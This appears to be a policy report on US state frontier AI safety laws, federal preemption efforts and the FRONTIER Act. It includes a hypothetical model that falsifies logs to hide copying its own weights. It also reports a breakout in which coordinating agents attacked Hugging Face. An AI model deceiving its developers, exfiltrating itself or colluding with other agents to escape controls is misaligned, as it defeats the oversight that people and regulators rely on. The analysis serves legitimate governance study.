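- A catastrophic risk comes true. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.
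- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco uses an unreleased model to maintain its software, including the software in its New York and Chicago offices. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, an engineer discovers that the model has been falsifying its logs to hide attempts to copy its own weights to an outside server. Nobody was testing for this behavior. The company's security team concludes that the model could have done catastrophic damage if it had escaped. The deception therefore makes the incident reportable, even though it did no harm.

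The company must report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9. It has until March 21 to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the engineer had found the model also tampering with a chemical plant's controls, the company would have had only until Tuesday morning to alert the police or another suitable authority.

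None of the three laws requires the company to switch the model off or warn the public, but the company must follow its own framework. If it promised there to suspend any model that deceives its monitors, and it keeps the model running, the attorney general in each state can seek a penalty. The Illinois auditor will also check whether the company kept its promises, with access to material that the public can't see. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public may first learn of the incident in early 2029, as part of an anonymous total.

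If the managers decide to keep quiet, a first violation would cost the company at most $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total. That is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. As in the two-company game, fines this small would rarely outweigh what a company gains by cutting corners. Damage to the company's reputation might matter more.

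The engineer could report the managers. SB 53's new protections cover her only if her job includes managing such risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. If her job doesn't include that, she would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations. That should be enough here, because the managers are breaking the law by not reporting. The older law would be less help to an engineer who thought that a model was dangerous but that the company had broken no rule.

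### New duties and old habits

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that some gave too little information or gave it inconsistently. So the laws' best-known requirement, publishing a safety framework, is mostly existing practice, and that practice wasn't very good. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Another group, SaferAI, rated companies' risk management, and the highest score was 34%.

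Other duties are new, at least as legal obligations. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They can't make materially misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. In California, and from 2027 in Illinois, they must give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously and get monthly updates on the company's response.

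The biggest change is that a developer can now be penalized for breaking its own safety promises. It can still change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in February 2026, more than a month after SB 53 took effect, and the law didn't forbid this. A law like this could encourage companies to promise less, since they risk a penalty for breaking a strict promise but not for writing a vague one. It's hard to say whether this has happened. Anthropic cited competition rather than legal risk, and OpenAI had loosened its framework months before SB 53 passed.

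### The first year under SB 53

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to have had any direct effect. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, which had applied for little more than a month.

That same month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for extra protection against misbehavior such as deception or sabotage in such models. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Before SB 53, a complaint like this could only have embarrassed OpenAI. The case also shows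 that a company can defend itself by pointing to unclear wording in its own framework.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much bigger test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported, and OpenAI traced them to a combination of its models, one of them unreleased. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined in. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Mission Local), though many people would expect a frontier AI safety law to cover it.

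The definition explains why. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. One could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and that this showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but the Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under any of the three laws. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped.

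The public found out anyway, from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is only weak evidence that the reporting rule was unnecessary. Hugging Face had already announced that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter private for long, whereas a breakout with no outside victim would have been easier to hide.

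California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), doesn't cite SB 53 as the basis. A coalition of attorneys general from other states also wrote to OpenAI, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mentions consumer protection and data privacy laws. The officials pursuing the most serious incident so far have therefore relied at least partly on existing general laws.

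Nobody appears to have shown that a developer delayed, changed or withdrew a model because of a state frontier AI law. OpenAI started rewriting its safety rules in 2026, but The Next Web attributes this to the breakout. Some effects would be hard for outsiders to see, such as a manager running an extra test to avoid a false statement. Companies can file incident reports and risk summaries through California's Cal OES web portal, but both are confidential, and the state has not published any counts.

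### Too weak, or as strong as could pass?

CSIS concludes from its comparison that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. It also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" because other states moved toward California's version once it had settled on one that companies could accept. The history of the RAISE Act fits this account well. Illinois is a partial exception, since its audit requirement survived after similar requirements failed in California and New York.

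The failure of SB 1047 may have delayed the advocates, but there is little sign that it left California with weaker rules than it would otherwise have had. Wiener might have had a law a year earlier if he had started with a modest bill, but OpenAI and other companies objected to SB 53 as well, so a modest bill would not have passed easily in 2024. SB 1047 also led to the expert report, which gave legislators recommendations from a group that the governor had chosen.

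Critics of the surviving laws also have a strong case. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake. CSIS itself says the measures most governments accept are a minimum common denominator. It points out that when Anthropic restricted Mythos, no authority could have forced it to, and another company might have released the model. None of the three state laws would give an authority the power to force such a restriction.

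The laws are therefore weak protection against a catastrophe, and they have mattered more as a starting point for other laws. CSIS finds the same core elements in the draft federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. In September Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). These would make it easier for California to require audits later, which Wiener predicted might happen under the next governor. Fortune reported that OpenAI publicly asked California for a stronger law a month after the hack. It's hard to know how much of this is due to the laws and how much to the hack, which alarmed people who had never heard of SB 53.

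*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports on critical safety incidents starting January 1, 2027. If the first report lists no incidents, it will be hard to tell whether developers had a safe year or the definition of an incident was too narrow to cover what went wrong. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions of covered models and developers by the same date, but its review does not include the definition of an incident.

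## How has the federal government tried to stop state AI laws?

Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have been trying since May 2025 to stop states from making or enforcing AI laws. By late November 2026 they had obtained neither a federal statute nor a court ruling that did so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). They had more success pressuring Republican state legislators, which required no legal authority.

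### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was a short passage in the 2025 budget bill. Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025) gives the text that a House committee released on May 11. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Automated decision systems could include software that screens job applicants or prices insurance, so the ban went far beyond frontier models. Before passing the bill on May 22, the House limited the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties.

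As a federal statute, this would have overridden state laws directly. It would also have suspended laws already in force, because it banned enforcement as well as new legislation.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the Byrd Rule it can't include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. So Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to qualify for extra funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that brings fast internet to places without it. The final version offered $500 million in new money.

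Senators disagreed about how much a state could lose. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats said in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the plan held all $42 billion hostage. Under Bullock's (2025) narrower reading of the final drafts in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a state could have turned down the new money and kept its AI laws, but taking a share would have put its other BEAD funds at risk.

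The opposition was broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also objected. Safety advocates were a small part of this coalition. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, led the final amendment and argued mostly about children, robocalls and deepfakes.

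Blackburn had briefly agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. She abandoned it on June 30, telling MeriTalk that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

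Probably fewer senators opposed preemption than that vote suggests. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that Cruz voted to remove his own language. By September he was saying the idea was "not at all dead".

### The defense bill

Congress passes a defense bill every year, so it is a tempting place to attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and White House AI adviser David Sacks led a push to add preemption of state AI laws to the bill. They wanted to head off regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act.

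Trump endorsed the idea, but Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed it. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision (Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Trump then announced he would act by executive order, saying there had to be "only One Rulebook".

### Executive Order 14365

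Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot override state law. Only Congress can pass a federal statute, and an agency can generally preempt state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The order therefore did not change a California developer's duties under state law.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave officials these jobs:

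- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and make those states ineligible for BEAD money meant for anything other than building networks.
- Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules.
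- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.
- Two presidential advisers would draft a preemption proposal for Congress.

The order's exemption for child safety laws applies only to its proposal for Congress, a limit that many summaries omit. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and agencies could still withhold grants because of one.

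Bullock compared the order with a draft leaked in November. The draft attacked SB 53 by name, called catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion" and blamed the state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". This is direct evidence that someone in the White House was reacting to safety advocates. But the final order left out all of these passages. The only state law it criticized by name was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which mainly addressed present-day harms. Bullock still thought SB 53 would probably become a target.

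Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026 (Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026)). But six weeks after the March 11 deadline, the Commerce Department had produced neither its list nor the broadband conditions, and the FTC had not issued its statement, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FCC didn't have to start until Commerce had published its list.

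The proposal for Congress was an exception. On March 20 the White House released a four-page framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The framework also covers subjects such as child protection and copyright. It has no legal force. House members have since drafted two preemption bills, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, but neither has become law.

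### The threat to broadband money

About $21 billion of BEAD money was left over after the administration cut the program's costs, and states had hoped to spend it on other things. In September 2026, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, said some of it would first go to homes and businesses that still lacked service. That process could take about nine months, and guidance on other uses would come later (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Nebraska is one of the states left waiting. By late November it had received about $57 million of its original $405 million and didn't know whether it would get the rest (Bamer, *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*).

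It isn't clear whether the federal government can legally withhold broadband money because of a state's AI laws. Congress allotted the money by formula, and AI rules have little to do with broadband cables. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* cites *NFIB v. Sebelius*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the program. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island also rejected the Transportation Department's attempt to make grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

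But Congress gave BEAD decisions unusual protection from lawsuits. In a case brought under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn a decision only if it resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around that limit by arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Even then, they could wait years for the money, and Bullock thought that prospect alone might discourage some of them from passing AI laws.

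### Three ways to attack a state law in court

#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. A law that treats local and outside businesses alike can still fail the *Pike* test if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

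The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like the RAISE Act fail this test because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that legislatures are supposed to make that judgment. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court emphasized that the main concern is discrimination against out-of-state businesses. The frontier AI laws apply equally to companies from any state. In *Pike*, the Court also distinguished the cantaloupe rule from safety laws, which courts have long allowed states to make.

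Manatt's lawyers take the challenge a little more seriously, but note that *Pike* cases depend on detailed facts and that courts often defer to states on public safety. A state that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted its own would be much more likely to lose.

#### Free speech

In one version of this argument, a model's answers are speech, so a state that makes a developer change them is dictating what the developer expresses. In another, the problem is that the state forces companies to publish information about their products. SB 53 looks more vulnerable to the second version. States can respond that they are regulating business conduct and that any effect on speech is incidental. Courts have often accepted that response, but they haven't settled how far it applies to AI.

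#### Implied preemption

There is little federal AI law for a state law to conflict with, which is a problem for this theory. The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI isn't one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called using the Communications Act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. The FTC argues that users expect an AI system to try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly distorts those answers for ideological reasons deceives them, which the FTC Act forbids. It concludes that a state law conflicts with the act if it requires a company to deceive users in this way, and is "impliedly preempted" to that extent. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI law as its example, though Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier.

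The second step is weak because a company that tells users how it has adjusted its system isn't deceiving them. The third is weaker still, because Colorado's law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and none of its requirements appears to have made a company produce a false answer. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would itself violate free speech by letting a federal agency judge which AI answers were accurate enough.

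Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also had doubts. A policy statement generally can't displace a state law by itself, although a company could cite it in court. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November.

### Colorado

Colorado passed the law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and school admissions. If an employer bought software that ranks job applicants, for example, the developer would have to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination and disclose how it did so. The employer would need a risk management policy and a yearly assessment of the software's effects. The law made an exception for tools that widened a pool of applicants to increase diversity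 or redress past discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill, but from the start he wanted it revised. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026. In March, a working group Polis had set up proposed replacing much of the law with simpler notices to consumers.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out its four claims:

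- The law would force xAI to change what its Grok model says.
- It regulated conduct outside Colorado and burdened interstate trade.
- Terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague.
- The diversity exception discriminated by race and other characteristics.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law. The privacy lawyer Alan Butler had predicted this approach in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). He argued that the department had no right to sue states over these laws on its own and would have to join companies' cases.

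The department relied only on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on any of the three theories above. It argued that if Colorado could find a developer liable from statistics alone, the developer would have to adjust its software by race and sex, which in hiring would mean discriminating against someone else. It also said the diversity exception authorized discrimination outright. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The equal protection argument would be little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't concern race or sex.

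Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, soon joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. The order protected companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

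That ruling never came, because Polis signed a replacement law on May 14. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) identifies it as SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

The administration got most of what it wanted in Colorado without a court ruling in its favor. The lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason, since the governor had wanted changes for two years and the working group's proposal came before xAI sued. But the suit may have helped by making delay look riskier to legislators.

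Even after the case, no court has decided the main legal questions: whether Colorado's original law violated free speech or equal protection rights, whether the FTC's theory is sound, and whether a state frontier AI law burdens interstate commerce too much.

### Pressure on Republican states

The White House had already found a quicker method. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, was sponsoring HB 286, which had the same size thresholds and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as SB 53. It also required a child protection plan from large developers whose chatbots had a million monthly users and could attract minors.

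A House committee passed the bill unanimously. White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it, without suggesting changes that would make it acceptable, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). On February 12 they wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that they were "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable". It died in the Senate. Legislators may have had other reasons to oppose it, and one senator argued that it would drive the AI industry out of Utah, but the letter clearly made it harder for Republicans to support. The child protection plan didn't save it. (Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate.)

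In Tennessee, the White House's intervention changed a bill instead of killing it. SB 2171, sponsored by Republican Senator Ken Yager, combined rules for frontier models with rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Yager praised the bill at a hearing on March 24, but two weeks later he backed an amendment that removed the frontier rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the administration generally opposed California-style safety requirements and let chatbot rules go ahead.

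In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill drew warnings that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funds. Virginia legislators held back on AI bills for a similar reason, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department still hadn't said which laws it considered onerous, which may have made the threat more effective because legislators couldn't be sure which bills were safe. Bills on frontier AI in Nebraska and Florida also stalled or lost provisions after federal pressure.

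### What states passed anyway

States continued to pass many AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although 10 of the other 21 were still in session.

States with more broadband funding to lose were not clearly more cautious about passing AI laws. As of July, states that had passed AI laws had an average of $742 million in BEAD funds, and the others had $921 million. Moving California into the first group, which is fairer now that Newsom has signed AI bills in September, reverses the result, to $874 million against $780 million. Party control also made little difference overall. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

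The subjects of state AI laws changed more than the totals. States passed 28 laws on data centers and 14 on companion chatbots, eight of the latter in states under full Republican control. In his order, Trump had told his advisers not to propose preempting most rules on child safety or data centers. That may have encouraged legislators to work on those subjects, though both were already popular. Broad laws against discrimination by AI systems almost disappeared.

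Illinois passed SB 315, a frontier AI bill, despite the administration's opposition to such laws, and Connecticut adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Both states have Democratic governments, as do California and New York. Utah could have become the first Republican state with a frontier AI law, which would have made such laws harder to dismiss as a Democratic project. The White House's influence over Republican legislators will matter in fewer states next year, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

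## Should Congress override state AI laws?

The moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. The main House proposal since then offers federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. This makes the choice harder for safety advocates, because a strong federal law might protect people better than three state laws do, while a weak one could undo much of what they have won.

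### The case for one national rule

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, since building a separate version for one state would rarely be practical. The company may therefore follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, leaving people in Texas with a policy that California's legislature chose. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, groups that want temporary preemption warned Congress that a few states could set national standards this way. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, complained of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would help China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

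Complying with different state rules also costs money. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large technology companies. He told a panel on December 1 that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require services to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do so. He said small businesses would find this hardest, and some might withdraw from states where compliance is difficult (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

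His example shows how state laws can conflict, but it comes from online safety law. The three frontier AI laws are so similar that they are much easier to reconcile, and most of their duties apply only to large developers. CSIS sees bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend. The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which vary more and affect many more firms.

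The best argument for a national rule on frontier models is that catastrophic risk is a national problem. A model that escapes from a server in California could do damage anywhere, and states have limited means to prevent it. Bullock (2026) makes this case in *Congress Should Do Something*, despite having opposed earlier attempts at preemption. Illinois will let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding, and the state's law gives no agency explicit power to write rules against that. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The US Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks if Congress gave it the power. But those standards might not be good. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary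 Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of the patchwork of state AI laws comes from CCIA, which lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google (CFO Dive). Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035.

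The smaller part of this, $39 billion, would come from cheaper contractors. Wagener expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion over the decade on consultants, accountants and other professional services. He assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% improvement in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

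The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. A gradual rise to that level adds about $3.2 trillion in output over the decade, and the federal government typically collects 17.3% of output in tax.

But Penn Wharton forecast AI's whole effect on the economy, and CCIA attributes all of it to preemption. In effect, Wagener compares a country that preempts state laws with one where AI adds nothing to growth for ten years. When Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, states had already passed more than a hundred AI laws, and Congress had not preempted any of them.

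The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions, in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Cheaper contractors | Extra tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA's estimate | 39 | 561 | 600 |
| Preemption raises adoption by 10%, not 20% | 19.5 | 561 | 580.5 |
| The same, and preemption causes half of AI's growth effect | 19.5 | 280.5 | 300 |
| The same, and preemption causes a tenth of AI's growth effect | 19.5 | 56.1 | 75.6 |

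Halving the adoption effect lowers the total by only 3%, because CCIA applies that effect only to the contractors. The total depends almost entirely on how much of AI's growth would disappear without preemption. CCIA gives reasons to expect some loss, but no evidence that close to all of the growth would disappear.

The estimated savings also depend heavily on the choice of forecast. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put them at up to $269 billion. That version assumed more savings from contractors ($65 billion) but only $1.2 trillion in extra output. Neither version uses data on what companies have spent to comply with state AI laws. Both also assume that Congress would preempt state AI laws broadly, so they are of little use for estimating the value of a bill that preempts only frontier safety laws.

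### How many state laws bind developers?

CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Texas enacted 12, North Dakota and Utah 10 each, Maryland and Montana 9 each, and California 3. The data come from the National Conference of State Legislatures and stop at July 10, 2025, before the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed their states' frontier laws.

CCIA doesn't separate laws that bind model developers from laws on other subjects, such as how people use AI. The number that bind developers is probably small. In November 2025, Bullock wrote that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers or on the companies that deploy their systems. Texas's TRAIGA, a 2025 law, does bind developers, but it places very little burden on ordinary ones because it targets people who deliberately build AI to make illegal deepfakes or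 sexual abuse images of children.

The three frontier laws impose real duties on developers, so the count of 131 understates what the largest companies face now. But a company training a model has to follow far fewer than 131 different sets of rules.

### The case for the states

Supporters of state laws point out that Congress hasn't passed a law of its own. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill the White House opposed, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on.

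Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the first big House bill on frontier AI came almost word for word from SB 53, which supports this view. States are still producing new ideas. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom presented an 85-page plan in Washington and called it "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The plan addresses AI systems that develop their own successors, examines whether an emergency shutdown mechanism is feasible, and would make companies disclose more about losses of control, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

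States can also correct mistakes at a smaller scale. Colorado replaced its law on discrimination by AI systems before the original took effect. A similar mistake in a federal law would affect the whole country, and Congress might take years to fix it.

Bullock finds support for gradual preemption in the history of other technologies. Cities were the main regulators of electricity at first, and states began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on electricity sales across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left them in charge of matters such as airport zoning. In both cases, Congress worked out its own policy before displacing a fairly narrow set of state laws.

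AI may develop too quickly for this to take decades. Bullock concedes that early state rules can become entrenched and do lasting harm, which is a reason for Congress to step in sooner. But AI's speed also makes a freeze on state laws more dangerous, because legislators couldn't respond to problems they hadn't foreseen. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of one proposed freeze.

### The Great American AI Act draft

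That freeze comes from a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4, 2026. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits by licensed outside bodies. In return, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, though states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said California would lose a law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking, and that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

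The line between development and use is hard to draw. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not only at how legislators worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain pig meat as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow the state to give. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development and strike the law down.

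For this reason, Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, despite calling it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then broke up the draft and, on July 23, introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much more specific about which state laws it would displace. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, third-party audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports.

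Section 9(c) spares four kinds of state law:

- general laws that don't target AI developers
- rules on using or deploying AI, as long as they don't tell developers how to train, test or release models
- laws protecting minors from AI systems
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, so California's and Illinois's protections for AI workers would probably survive.

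The bill would give the public something in return. It would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and enforce the federal rules themselves. The largest developers would need a licensed verifier with access to their internal records at any time. The verifier would have to judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, which none of the state laws clearly requires.

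The bill also leaves gaps that states couldn't fill. Its framework and audit duties would begin up to a year after it became law, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that the bill's ban on state rules would take effect immediately. The ban has no end date, and ARI expects the market for licensed verifiers to take years to develop.

The ban on state laws also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The ban protects anyone who builds an AI model. Federal officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power, its developer might have no federal duties,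 and no state could require the developer to disclose or audit the model's catastrophic risks. Newsom cited the danger of smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047.

The clause on incident reports is also broad. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. If a state required developers of medical AI systems to report injuries to patients, a developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act overrides the requirement. ARI worries about this kind of reading, though the state could reply that it was only regulating how hospitals and doctors use AI.

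### Trahan's switch to a federal floor

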